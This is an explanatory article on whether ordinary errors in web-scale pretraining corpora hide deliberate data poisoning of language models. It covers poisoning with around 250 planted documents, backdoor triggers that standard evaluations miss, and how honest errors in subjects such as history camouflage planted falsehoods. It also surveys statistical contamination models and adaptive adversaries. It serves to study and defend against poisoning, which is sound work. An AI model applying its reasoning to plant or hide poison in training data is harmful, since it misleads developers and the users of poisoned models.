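# Natural noise in web-scale training corpora as cover for targeted data poisoning

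## The question and the background it needs

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning system's training data to change what the trained system does. Much of the training data for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. The web is also full of text that is wrong for ordinary reasons. People misremember dates, scanning software runs two columns together, and old pages contradict newer ones. If those errors hide a small amount of planted text, a developer may train on it without noticing.

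The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), dates the first known case of data poisoning to 2006, when researchers fed misleading traffic to software that wrote signatures for computer worms. In 2016 Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay after less than a day because users had poisoned it through their conversations. Tay kept learning from the public after its release, whereas poison in web text acts before a model has any users.

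### What a model trains on

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. This stage is called pretraining, and the collection is the pretraining corpus. Later stages use far less data and turn the model into an assistant that answers questions. Most web-scale corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive that has been growing for 18 years and holds more than 250 billion web pages, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). Developers strip out the page markup, remove duplicates and filter out what looks like junk.

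Developers measure a training corpus in documents and tokens. A document is one item as the developer collected it, usually the text of a single web page. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, the smallest piece of text that the model handles. Programs called tokenizers split text into tokens in different ways, so the same text can have several token counts. *Neurograf v1* (2026) makes this point and also gives the size of its Romanian corpus in words. The corpus has 175.7 million documents containing 92.4 billion words, or 131 billion tokens under its own tokenizer. That is about 1.4 tokens per word and 750 tokens per document.

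Documents vary widely in length. The Brazilian-Portuguese corpus in *Manacá-1B* (2026) averages about 600 tokens per document, while the scientific articles in *SciLaD* (2025) average about 6,000. General web text is closer to the low end. The corpus released with *Essential-Web v1.0* has 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, or roughly 1,000 tokens per document.

No one could read a web-scale training corpus in full. The largest training corpus in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) has 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. A person who spent three minutes on each document would need 13 million hours, or about 6,500 working years. This corpus is small by current standards; the one in *Essential-Web v1.0* is some 90 times larger. Contradictions would also be hard to spot, because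 two conflicting pages may be a hundred million documents apart. A reader who noticed the conflict would still have to find out which page was right.

Machines can go through the whole text, but this takes a lot of computing. Essential AI ran a small language model over all 23.6 billion documents in its *Essential-Web v1.0* corpus to label each one by subject, page type, technical correctness, extraction errors and other categories. The job kept 512 processors busy for about a week. Developers can use these labels to pull out the mathematics or drop the advertisements. However, a label for technical correctness records only a machine's judgement that a page is wrong, not why it is wrong.

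Training data is also harder to check because, as NIST points out, usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a model. A published dataset is often a list of links to servers that other people run. Outsiders can check even less, since few developers publish details of what they trained on.

### Noise, poison and the terms for them

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural noise | Errors, contradictions and garbled text that are in the corpus without anyone intending to influence a model | A scanner merges two columns of print and produces a technique that does not exist |
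| Poison | Text that someone places in the corpus on purpose to change a model's behaviour | A page gives a false founding year for a firm, and its author wants models to repeat it |
| Targeted poisoning | Poisoning meant to change the output on chosen inputs while leaving average performance alone | The model gets that firm's founding year wrong and other dates right |
| Backdoor | A planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is in the input | The model writes English, but switches to German after a certain phrase |
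| Trigger | The cue that sets off a backdoor | That phrase |

The scanner in the first row is a real case. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s, in which digitising software had joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next. The term turned up decades later in Iranian papers, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When the researchers gave language models snippets of the original articles to complete, GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term and earlier models did not. They judged Common Crawl the most likely route, based on what is public about each model's training data. As far as anyone knows, no one planted the term deliberately to influence a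 model.

Natural noise can include deliberately deceptive text, as long as the text was not written to change a model. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows the withdrawal of scientific papers, reported on the same phrase as a "fingerprint", an oddity that investigators take as a sign of a paper mill. Paper mills are businesses that sell sham research articles, deceiving journals and employers. Their output still counts as natural noise under the definition above because they are not trying to influence language models. The same goes for satire, spam, and the false entries that publishers of maps and dictionaries plant to catch copyists.

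The background rate ε is the share of the corpus that is natural noise. It can also be defined as the share of noise within the text on one subject, and the two rates may differ widely, because a mostly sound corpus can contain very poor text about an obscure illness. The poison count k is the number of documents the attacker plants, and the poison fraction δ is the share of the corpus those documents make up.

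Targeted poisoning differs from the cruder kind that NIST calls availability poisoning, which degrades a model on everything. Developers can usually catch a general collapse with ordinary performance tests, but a model that is wrong about one firm passes those tests unless one of them covers that firm. The word "targeted" comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into fixed categories, where it meant changing one specific label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the old division into targeted and untargeted attacks does not cover every case once a model writes free text. An attacker might want a wrong fact, a slanted tone, a refusal or gibberish, none of which is a label. The looser definition in the table covers all of these.

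Targeted poisoning does not require a backdoor, which is a special case. Without one, the false founding year would reach every user who asked about the firm, however they worded the question. With a backdoor, the behaviour stays hidden until the trigger appears, so standard evaluations can miss it, as Souly and colleagues observe. The distinction also affects how natural noise could matter to the attack. A false founding year competes with whatever else the corpus contains about the firm, right or wrong, whereas a trigger can be a string of characters that almost nobody else has ever typed, leaving little or no other text for it to compete with.

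### The same words, honest or planted

In 1934 the Merriam company published a dictionary that included a nonexistent word, "dord", defined as density. According to Merriam-Webster, a chemistry consultant had sent in a slip listing "D or d" as an abbreviation for density, and the staff misread it as a word. In 2001 the *New Oxford American Dictionary* included "esquivalience", defined as the wilful avoidance of one's duties, which the editors had made up to catch copyists. A reader could not tell from the two definitions alone which entry was a mistake and which was a trap. We know from the publishers' records and the editors' admissions.

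Sometimes the available records don't show whether an error was deliberate. Google Maps once showed a settlement called Argleton in empty fields in Lancashire, and people who looked into it have proposed both a mistake and a copyright trap as explanations.

The same false statement can be written by mistake or on purpose. Suppose a firm opened in 1978 and a web page gives the year as 1987. The author may have swapped two digits by accident or planted the wrong year, but the text is identical either way. It also becomes the same tokens, so at the same point in training it has exactly the same effect on the model. A filter that looks only at that page can do no better than guess whether the error was deliberate.

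Falsehood is hard to detect from wording alone. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a keyword filter could remove "vegetative electron microscopy" from a corpus, but would also remove legitimate references to the phrase, including their own article.

A defender therefore has to look beyond the single page. They can check who published the text, when, and what else came from the same source, and they can look for patterns across documents. For example, 250 pages that give the same wrong year may be suspicious in a way that one page isn't, although honest people often copy each other's mistakes. How much this evidence helps depends on what the attacker knows and can do, which statisticians specify in formal models of contaminated data.

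### One corpus, three questions

Put numbers to it. The corpus has 260 billion tokens, taken as 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of those documents are poison, a count that also comes from the experiments of Souly and colleagues. So k is 250 and δ is just under one in a million:

δ = 250 / 260,000,000 ≈ 0.0000962%

δ depends on the assumed document length of 1,000 tokens, while the count k stays at 250 throughout. The poison would be one document in about 1.7 million if the documents were as short as those in *Manacá-1B*, and one in about 170,000 if they were as long as the articles in *SciLaD*. The share of tokens is slightly different. The planted documents in the experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, which made them 0.00016% of the training text.

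When an attack has a narrow subject, measuring the planted documents as a fraction of the whole corpus can be misleading. Suppose 5,000 of the 260 million documents mention the firm from the table, including all 250 planted ones. The planted documents are then about a millionth of the corpus but 5% of the documents that mention the firm.

Does natural noise hide these 250 documents? "Hide" can mean several things here, and the answer may differ from one meaning to another.

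*Does noise make the model easier or harder to influence?* This question is about the trained model, and it applies even if nobody is searching the corpus for planted text. It compares two models trained on corpora that contain the same 250 planted documents, where one corpus is nearly free of error and the other is full of it. The errors might dilute the planted text until it has little effect, or they might leave the model with such weak evidence about the firm that a small amount of planted text is enough to sway it.

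*Does noise hide the fact that someone poisoned the corpus?* A defender asking this examines the whole corpus and wants a yes or no answer, but it is hard to know what the corpus would have looked like without an attacker. If 1% of documents contained an error, for example, there would be 2.6 million flawed documents, and the attacker would have raised that number by about one part in 10,000. Nobody knows the web's background error rate that precisely, so counting errors would not reveal the attack. A useful test would need a narrower feature that distinguishes planted text from honest mistakes.

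*Does noise hide which documents are poison?* A defender who wants to delete the planted text and keep the rest must determine whether each document was planted. This can be impossible even when the defender is certain that the corpus was poisoned. A fair die thrown 6,000 times will show about 1,000 sixes. If 1,200 come up, the die is almost surely loaded, but no one can tell which 200 sixes the loading added. Finding the planted documents is at least as hard as detecting that they exist, because proving that a single document was planted also proves that someone poisoned the corpus.

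A developer who knows only that a corpus contains poison can discard an entire suspect source or train on other data, but either may lose a lot of good text. To remove only the 250 poisoned documents, the developer must know which ones they are, which is harder to learn. NIST warns that detecting poisoned data in a large training corpus "may be very difficult" when discussing filters that try to remove individual samples. The warning is therefore about finding the documents, and it doesn't address whether a developer could at least learn that the corpus contains poison.

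The influence of planted text on a model does not always match how easily either kind of search can find it. Text that no one will ever find may have no effect on the model, in which case its going undetected does no harm. A model may also change so visibly that its users notice the poisoning from its answers, while the documents responsible remain unfound among the 260 million.

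## How much error a web corpus contains without an attacker

The background error rate ε is hard to measure because web text contains many kinds of error, and each requires a different check. A reader can recognise a page of scrambled characters on sight but has to consult another source to detect a wrong date that looks plausible.

| Kind of natural noise | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
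| Garbled or random text | A program decodes a page with the wrong character set and saves nonsense | The page alone |
| Spam | One operator fills thousands of sites with worthless text to attract visitors | The page, and often a view across many sites |
| Wrong label | A corpus files a Czech page as Slovak | The page and its label |
| Factual error | A newspaper prints "Washington State" instead of "Oregon" | A reliable outside source |
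| Contradiction | Two encyclopedia articles imply different ages for the same architect | Both texts |
| Outdated claim | A page from 2013 names a mayor who has since left office | The page's date and a current source |
| Sincere misinformation | Someone recommends a remedy that they wrongly believe works | Outside evidence, often from an expert |

These kinds of error overlap. An outdated claim usually contradicts a newer page. Sincere misinformation is also a factual error, but people who believe it will repeat it instead of correcting it as they would a misprint.

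### Garbled text, spam and wrong labels

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) list decoding errors, abandoned websites and sites' anti-crawler measures as sources of garbled text in web crawls. They trained small language models on text containing 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens, and the models' prediction error rose surprisingly little. They chose those percentages for the experiment, so they don't show how much garbled text the web contains.

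Filtering statistics give a rough idea of the raw web. Essential AI began *Essential-Web v1.0* with 248.4 billion documents and had 34.8 billion left after removing duplicates and non-English pages. Its quality rules then removed 32.1% of those. The rules target pages that are very short, repeat the same phrases or contain few real words, among other things. Many such pages are harmless menus or product lists, so the 32.1% figure does not measure how many English web pages are garbled.

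In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, a public corpus that covers more than a thousand languages. An AI agent looked for systematic defects that remained after filtering and turned each one into a rule that a computer could apply to every document. A native speaker then judged samples of the matching pages without knowing which rule had picked them.

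The largest find was a content farm of machine-generated pages spread over 2,851 sites on Firebase, a free hosting service. It made up 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, and FineWeb2's filters had let it through. The speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages defective, meaning junk or not really in Slovak. Rules for adult spam matched about another 0.4% of the corpus. The agent also suspected a group of apparently machine-translated sites, but the speaker found only 1 defective page in 14 among them, no worse than in randomly chosen text.

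These counts are exact for pages that match a rule, but the auditors do not know how much spam the rules miss. Only the random comparison sample can be used to estimate an overall rate. The speaker found 2 defective pages in 25, or 8%, and with so few pages the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 25%.

The rate also changes quickly. The content farm was almost absent from crawls before 2022 but supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from early 2023. A developer could not have predicted this by measuring spam in 2021.

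Labels matter less in pretraining than in other machine learning, because a model learns from the text itself. But developers still sort documents by language, and they make mistakes. In the Slovak corpus, a rule for finding Czech text filed as Slovak matched 0.12% of documents, and a rule for finding pages that mix the two languages matched 0.17%. The speaker found defects in about half of the sample for the first rule and four-fifths of the sample for the second.

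*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) mentions a project in which 51 volunteers, who together spoke 70 languages, checked whether five multilingual corpora contained the languages they listed. *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024) reports that earlier auditors found serious quality problems, especially in languages with little text online, and notes that there were few such audits.

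### False statements on the open web

The closest thing to a factual error rate for general web text is in an appendix to *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a paper about training models on text that they generate themselves. To compare the accuracy of generated and real documents, the researchers had a language model classify 10,000 random documents from a filtered English web corpus. It labeled 1.81% "factual error" and 66.74% "no factual error". The remaining 31.44% were opinions, diaries and other text the model couldn't check. Excluding those, the error rate is about 2.6%.

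If the same 1.81% held for the corpus of 260 million documents, 4.7 million would contain errors, or nearly 19,000 for each of the 250 documents an attacker plants.

The true figure is probably much higher than 1.81%. Sampling error is only about a quarter of a percentage point, but the judging was crude. The instructions gave the model no reference works, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. They also asked for a single verdict on each document, so a long page with one wrong date could easily pass. The sample also came from a version of DCLM-baseline, which *Essential-Web v1.0* describes as keeping only the top 10% of documents by a quality score.

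Counting the errors in each document would be better. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model to do this for part of a 400-billion-token web corpus, but to choose better training documents rather than to estimate the web's error rate.

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 fixed a wrong word, most often a name; 79 a wrong number, date or unit; 30 a longer phrase; and 4 a grammatical slip. Most of these honest errors changed one word or number in an otherwise sound article, as a planted false founding year would. The corrections cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because a newspaper corrects only the mistakes that someone notices.

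In 49 of the 234 cases, the writer had picked a wrong character with the same sound, got the number of digits wrong, or confused a unit or period. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one such error among 620 wrong answers from language models. The type of error can therefore hint at whether a person or a machine made it, but not at whether it was deliberate.

None of these studies gives a rate for outdated claims or sincere misinformation, and both are difficult to count. Counting outdated claims requires knowing when each statement stopped being true, and corpora such as Essential-Web combine crawls from 2013 to 2024. Counting sincere misinformation requires knowing what the author believed, which the text alone is not enough to determine.

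### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Researchers have measured one kind of error more carefully in the English Wikipedia, which is much smaller and better maintained than a web corpus. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep et al., 2025) examines how often a fact in the encyclopedia contradicts something else in it. A fact here is a short statement that someone can check on its own, such as "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936".

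They drew 700 facts at random from the encyclopedia as it stood on 1 November 2024. For each fact, a program called CLAIRE, built on a language model, searched Wikipedia for conflicting passages, looked up unfamiliar terms and checked whether two passages were about the same person or thing. It flagged 44 facts. People then went through the flagged facts and confirmed 23 of them, which is 3.3% of the sample. The margin of error at 99% confidence follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

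2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 / 700) ≈ 0.017

The interval around the 3.3% estimate runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, which Semnani and colleagues calculate as 37.6 million to 121.9 million facts across the whole encyclopedia. They call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions, and nobody checked the 656 facts it did not flag.

Even for Wikipedia, the top of the interval is three times the bottom. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it to half a percentage point would take a sample of about 8,500 facts. If developers knew the share of flawed documents in a corpus of 260 million no more precisely than this, their uncertainty would span nearly 9 million documents, making it hard to tell from error rates whether 250 more had been added.

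A contradiction rate also differs somewhat from an error rate. The statement about Costa, a Brazilian architect, comes from the article on his colleague Oscar Niemeyer. Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34 in 1936. Both statements count as contradicted, but only one of them may be wrong. An error that no other article touches on does not count. If one article puts a population at 4.8 million and another at 5 million, whether they conflict depends on how much rounding the checker accepts.

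The Wikipedia result also suggests that 1.81% is too low for web documents. Suppose a page makes ten checkable statements, and each independently has a 3.3% chance of contradicting something elsewhere. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.967¹⁰, or about 29%. Even if only half of the contradicted statements are false, about 15% of such pages would contain a falsehood. The true figure could be near 1.81% only if web pages were far more accurate than Wikipedia.

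Contradictions in Wikipedia also produce wrong labels in datasets built from it. FEVEROUS, a test for fact-checking programs, labels claims according to whether Wikipedia supports them. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims marked as supported also had evidence against them elsewhere in Wikipedia, so the label depended on which article the dataset's makers had consulted. In AmbigQA, a set of questions that are supposed to have unique answers, 4.0% of the examples conflicted with something in Wikipedia.

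### What the contradictions are about, and how well software finds them

Twenty-three confirmed cases are too few to sort into types, so Semnani and colleagues built a larger collection, WikiCollide. They started from 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important, used a language model to pick out facts likely to be contradicted, and had people check them. Of the 955 facts in the final collection, 331 (34.7%) contradict another passage. This share reflects how the facts were selected, so it is not an error rate for Wikipedia.

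Numerical discrepancies account for 54.7% of the 331 contradictions. The two numbers differ by one in a little under half of these, often because two articles give neighbouring years for the same event. Logical conflicts make up 17.5% of the total, differing definitions 10.6%, and conflicts over the timing or order of events 7.9%. The rest involve mixed-up names, categories and places. An attacker who plants a wrong year therefore adds to the most common type of contradiction in the collection.

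The best automatic detector scored an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 75.1% on the half of WikiCollide reserved for testing. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen contradicted fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The same detector classified 69.3% of the test facts correctly, compared with 59% for labeling every fact consistent.

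This score probably understates what software can do now. The selection had already removed many obviously consistent facts, which made the test harder than ordinary text. The detector also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and much stronger models have come out since.

### How the rate varies by subject

Semnani and colleagues also report rates by subject. History has the highest rate at 17.7%, followed by everyday life at 16.9% and society and social sciences at 14.3%. The rate is 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. They suggest that narrative subjects are more prone to contradiction than those that demand technical precision.

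These percentages do not fit the overall rate of 3.3%. All five are above it, yet according to the main text of the paper they come from the same random sample, and an overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts. An appendix describes them as rates of "potentially inconsistent" claims, which suggests counting all 44 flagged facts instead of the 23 confirmed ones. That raises the overall rate to 6.3%, but four of the five subjects are still higher. Subjects that the text doesn't list could bring the average down, but then mathematics would be a strange example of a low rate.

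The caption of the accompanying chart has the phrase "distribution of inconsistencies", so the numbers might instead be each subject's share of the total. Shares of the total don't fit the random sample either, because no whole number of facts is 17.7% of 44 or 23. The percentages may come from a different set of facts. Even if they describe the random sample, its 44 flagged facts are spread over at least five subjects and average fewer than nine per subject, which is too few for a precise rate.

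The ranking of subjects is more believable than the exact error rates, and a threefold difference between subjects would matter a great deal to a targeted attack. In the example of the firm mentioned in 5,000 documents, the attacker planted 250 of them with a false founding year. If honest authors got the year wrong at the mathematics rate of 5.6%, about 270 of the other 4,750 documents would be wrong, roughly as many as the attacker planted. At the history rate of 17.7%, about 840 would be wrong, more than three times the number planted.

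### Text written by machines

A growing share of the web comes from language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, going back to 2019, and ran software that recognises the style of AI writing. They corrected for the software's errors, using error rates estimated from texts of known origin and from crawls made before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text.

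The share of AI text depends on the kind of site. It is 11.6% among the sites most central in the web's network of links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% among the least central, which include small businesses and personal pages. It is lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

Visokay and colleagues measured authorship and did not check whether the pages were accurate, but AI text counts as natural noise only where it is wrong or garbled. Results in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* hint that AI text may contain more errors than real documents. The same model found factual errors in 1.81% of real documents and in 8.65% and 15.09% of two sets of generated ones. But the generator was a small model trained to imitate web pages, and commercial chatbots may be considerably more accurate.

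About a quarter of all pages contain AI text, so signs of machine writing are very weak evidence that someone planted a document. The growth of AI text also makes older crawls a poor baseline for judging newer ones. Its share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. A developer who looked for an attack by comparing a 2026 crawl with one from 2021 would find enormous changes that no attacker had caused.

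## Models of contaminated data

Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied how to learn from data when some unknown part of it is corrupt. They describe the problem with contamination models, which specify how much of a sample may be corrupt and what the adversary, the person corrupting it, knows. They assume the adversary does as much damage as the model allows. A method that withstands every such adversary also withstands the same amount of accidental corruption, so one theory covers both natural noise and poison.

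In these models, a corpus is a sample from a probability distribution over all the documents people might write. The learner uses the sample to infer properties of the clean distribution, P, which has no errors.

### From Huber's mixture to the adaptive adversary

The models run roughly from the weakest adversary to the strongest.

| Model | What the adversary knows when choosing | What the adversary can do |
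|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | The clean distribution | Add documents, each an independent draw from one bad distribution |
| Total variation | The clean distribution | Shift the distribution by a limited amount, adding some documents and removing others |
| Oblivious with coordination | The clean distribution | Add a fixed number of documents, planned as a group |
| Malicious noise | Also the examples drawn so far | Replace the examples that chance picks out |
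| Adaptive additive | Also the whole clean sample | Add documents |
| Strong contamination, or nasty noise | Also the whole clean sample | Replace any documents, up to a limit |

The statistician Peter Huber proposed his model in 1964. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) build on it in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*. Every document comes from a mixture:

(1 − ε)P + εN

Each document is clean with probability 1 − ε and comes from the noise distribution N with probability ε. N can be any distribution, so the model covers both garbled text and wrong dates.

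The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 52% of the time are 2% apart. An adversary with a budget of 1% may replace P with any distribution within 1% of it. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that this adversary is strictly stronger than Huber's because it can both add and remove data. If 0.5% of documents concern a rare illness, this adversary could remove all of them, while Huber's, with the same budget, could only reduce their share to 0.495%.

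Both adversaries are oblivious, meaning that they act without seeing the sample. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) also considers an oblivious adversary who plans the bad data as a group and so could write exactly 250 documents, no two alike. In Huber's model, the documents would be independent draws, and their number would vary by chance around 250, typically between about 220 and 280.

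An adaptive adversary sees the whole clean sample first. Under strong contamination, they can then replace any documents, up to the permitted fraction, so they can delete the most informative ones.

An attacker who publishes web pages can add documents to a corpus but usually cannot delete other people's, so the additive models fit best. The attacker has to publish before the developer collects the data, but can use older public crawls to estimate what the data will contain. They therefore know more than an oblivious adversary but less than an adaptive one.

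Learning theorists developed similar models for classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li analysed it in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In this model, the adversary may replace only examples selected independently at random with a fixed probability, and it knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) gave the adversary more power by letting it see all the examples and choose which to corrupt. Nasty noise is therefore strong contamination applied to labelled data.

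### Natural noise and poison in one mixture

A corpus that contains both natural noise and poison is a mixture of three distributions, where Q is the distribution of the poison:

(1 − ε − δ)P + εN + δQ

The amount of contamination depends on what the developer wants to recover. If they want the truth, P, then both N and Q count as contamination, and the total is ε + δ. If ε is the 1.81% rate of factual errors and δ is one in a million, the total is 1.8101%, nearly all of it natural noise.

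A developer might want only the model they would have trained without an attack, including its errors. They can then treat P and N together as the clean distribution and count only δ as contamination. This makes any guarantee far tighter, but P and N together must then satisfy the guarantee's assumptions about clean data. Proofs often assume that clean data follows a simple formula, which is implausible for web text with all its spam and mistakes.

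If the poison distribution Q were identical to the natural noise distribution N, no analysis of the text could reveal the attack, but the poison would have no more effect than a little extra natural noise. A targeted attacker therefore needs Q to differ from N somewhere.

### Why the median survives when the mean does not

The standard example replaces documents with single numbers. Suppose the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner has to estimate its centre.

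Kamath (2025) shows in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that an adversary who changes a single value can move the mean, the obvious estimate, as far as they like. For example, adding a million to one of 1,000 measurements moves the mean by 1,000, and adding a larger number moves it further.

The median is the middle value when the measurements are in order. Moving one value further out does not change which value is in the middle, so an adversary can affect the median only through the number of bad values on each side of it. The worst case in Huber's model puts all of them on the same side, say the right. Half of all the data must lie to the left of the median, and all of that half is clean. If m is the distance from the true centre to the median, and Φ(m) is the share of clean values to the left of it, then:

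(1 − ε − δ) × Φ(m) = 1/2

When the contamination is small, the solution is approximately m = 1.25 × (ε + δ). With 2% contamination the median moves by about 0.026 standard deviations, however extreme the bad values are. An adversary who can also delete clean values from the left can roughly double the shift, to 0.050.

The median breaks down only when half the data is bad. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the rate at which the median's error grows as contamination approaches that point. The growth is slow, and the formula above gives a shift of only 2.1 standard deviations at 49% contamination.

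A cleverer estimate could not do better, as an example with two coins shows. If we toss a fair coin many times and replace a random 1.96% of the results with heads, about 50.98% of the final results will be heads. If we instead toss a coin that lands heads 52% of the time and replace a random 1.96% of the results with tails, the share of heads will be about 0.9804 × 52%, which is also 50.98%. Someone who sees only the final results can't tell which coin produced them, no matter how many tosses there are.

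The same construction works for any two clean distributions whose total variation distance is at most t/(1 − t), where t is the total contamination, as Chen and colleagues' theorem requires. For t = 1.96%, the limit is 2%, which is the distance between the two coins. The adversary adds to each distribution whatever it lacks compared with the other, so both become the same mixture.

Diakonikolas and Kane apply this argument to Gaussians. With 2% contamination, two Gaussians whose centres are 0.051 standard deviations apart can produce identical data. Any estimate must miss at least one centre by at least half that distance, or 0.026, which is exactly the most that Huber's adversary can move the median. Kearns and Li use the same kind of argument for classifiers to prove that a learner can achieve an error rate below e only if the rate of malicious noise is below e/(1 + e). For 90% accuracy,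 less than about 9% of the examples can be bad.

More data does not remove this error. Kamath gives the median's error as proportional to 1/√n plus the contaminated fraction, where n is the number of measurements. The 1/√n term comes from random sampling and shrinks as n grows, but the contaminated fraction does not. With 260 million measurements, 1/√n is about 0.00006. Natural noise at 1.81% could move the median by 0.023 standard deviations, hundreds of times the typical sampling error. The 250 poisoned values could move it by only about a millionth of a standard deviation, about 60 times less than the sampling error.

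These figures assume that the clean data follows a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. If the learner can assume only that the clean data has limited variance, Diakonikolas and Kane report that the unavoidable error is proportional to the square root of the contamination. For a contamination of one millionth, the square root is one thousandth, so the same 250 values could cause about a thousand times more error. Text is probably closer to this case, because much of it is rare.

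Describing a document also takes many numbers, and robust estimation becomes harder as the count, d, grows. Taking the median of each number separately can give an error proportional to √d, which is 100 times larger for 10,000 numbers than for one. The statistician John Tukey devised a kind of median that avoids this growth in error, but nobody knows a fast way to compute it. In 2016 two teams found fast algorithms that largely solved the problem for Gaussian data. Apart from ordinary sampling error, the error of one of these algorithms does not grow with d.

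### When seeing the data helps the adversary

An adaptive adversary, which sees the sample, can do far more damage to a badly designed method than an oblivious one, which does not. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange et al., 2022) gives an example. A program receives a long series of fair coin tosses and answers yes if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. This happens about 1% of the time, and an oblivious adversary can barely change that. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and force a yes by changing at most 50 tosses.

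The remedy is to collect a larger sample and run the program on a random part of it. The adversary doesn't know which part the program will use, so they can't control the count precisely. Blanc, Lange and colleagues prove that this works for any program when the adversary can only add data. Huber's mixture, malicious noise and adaptive additive poisoning are therefore equivalent, apart from the amount of data the learner needs. Blanc, Lange and colleagues also prove that programs that use the data only to estimate averages are equally robust to both kinds of adversary without this remedy.

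They conjectured that the equivalence also holds for other kinds of corruption, including deletion. Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved this in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. Suppose an adaptive adversary may change half of a set of fair coin tosses. By changing whichever side is rarer, the adversary can make the results all heads half the time and all tails the other half. No single biased coin behaves like this, but an oblivious adversary could imitate it by choosing at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed one. The proof shows that, for any adaptive adversary, some random choice among oblivious strategies can closely imitate it once the learner uses only a random part of the data.

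The theorem lets researchers prove a result against the weaker adversary and extend it to the stronger one. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) uses it this way to cover nasty noise.

In Blanc and Valiant's general bound, a program that uses n documents needs a larger sample, whose size grows with n⁴ times the square of the logarithm of the number of possible documents. For n = 1,000, n⁴ alone is a trillion, about four times the number of pages in Common Crawl. The theorem therefore holds in principle but is not practical to apply at the scale of pretraining.

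Some of this increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant study how to estimate the number of values a distribution can produce when all are equally likely. For a million values, about a thousand draws are enough against an oblivious adversary who deletes data, but about a million are needed against an adaptive one, ignoring logarithmic factors. With only a thousand draws, the learner has to rely on how often values repeat, and an adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats.

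The equivalence can also fail completely when the number of possible data points is infinite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a problem that a learner can solve when an oblivious adversary adds data but not when an adaptive one does. They describe the problem as somewhat contrived. Their result does not contradict the theorem about finite sets, which applies to the set of all documents up to any fixed length.

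These results bear on whether developers should keep their training data secret. Canonne and colleagues call secrecy a potential partial defence, because an adversary who can't see the data has to be oblivious. Secrecy doesn't change how much data a learner needs to estimate the centre of a Gaussian, but it does change how much the learner needs to test whether the centre is at zero. With 1% contamination and a very large number of dimensions, the test needs about 100 times more data against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one, again ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the test that needs less data takes an impractical amount of computing, and Canonne and colleagues give evidence that any fast test needs the larger amount even against an oblivious adversary. Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data is not much more robust than public data.

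*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two noise models from learning theory. A nasty adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, while a malicious adversary can corrupt only examples selected at random. This difference matters little to a learner with unlimited computing time, which can try every possible rule and keep the one that fits best, so the paper focuses on programs that run in a reasonable time.

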